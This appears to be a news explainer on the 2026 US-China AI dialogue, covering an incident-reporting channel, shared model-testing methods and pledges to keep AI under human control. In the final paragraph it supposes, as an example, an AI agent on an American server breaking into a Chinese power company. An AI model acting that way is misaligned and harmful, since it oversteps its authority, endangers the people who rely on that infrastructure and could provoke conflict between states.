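The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit development. In September they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

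At the meeting on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be positive. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though neither side announced a major breakthrough.

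An incident channel could still help prevent retaliation if, for example, an AI agent on an American server broke into a Chinese power company and the United States could quickly explain what had happened. Shared testing methods could later help inspectors agree on what to look for. But a limit on development would require each government to open its data centres to the other, and Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain even the current goodwill. The presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December.
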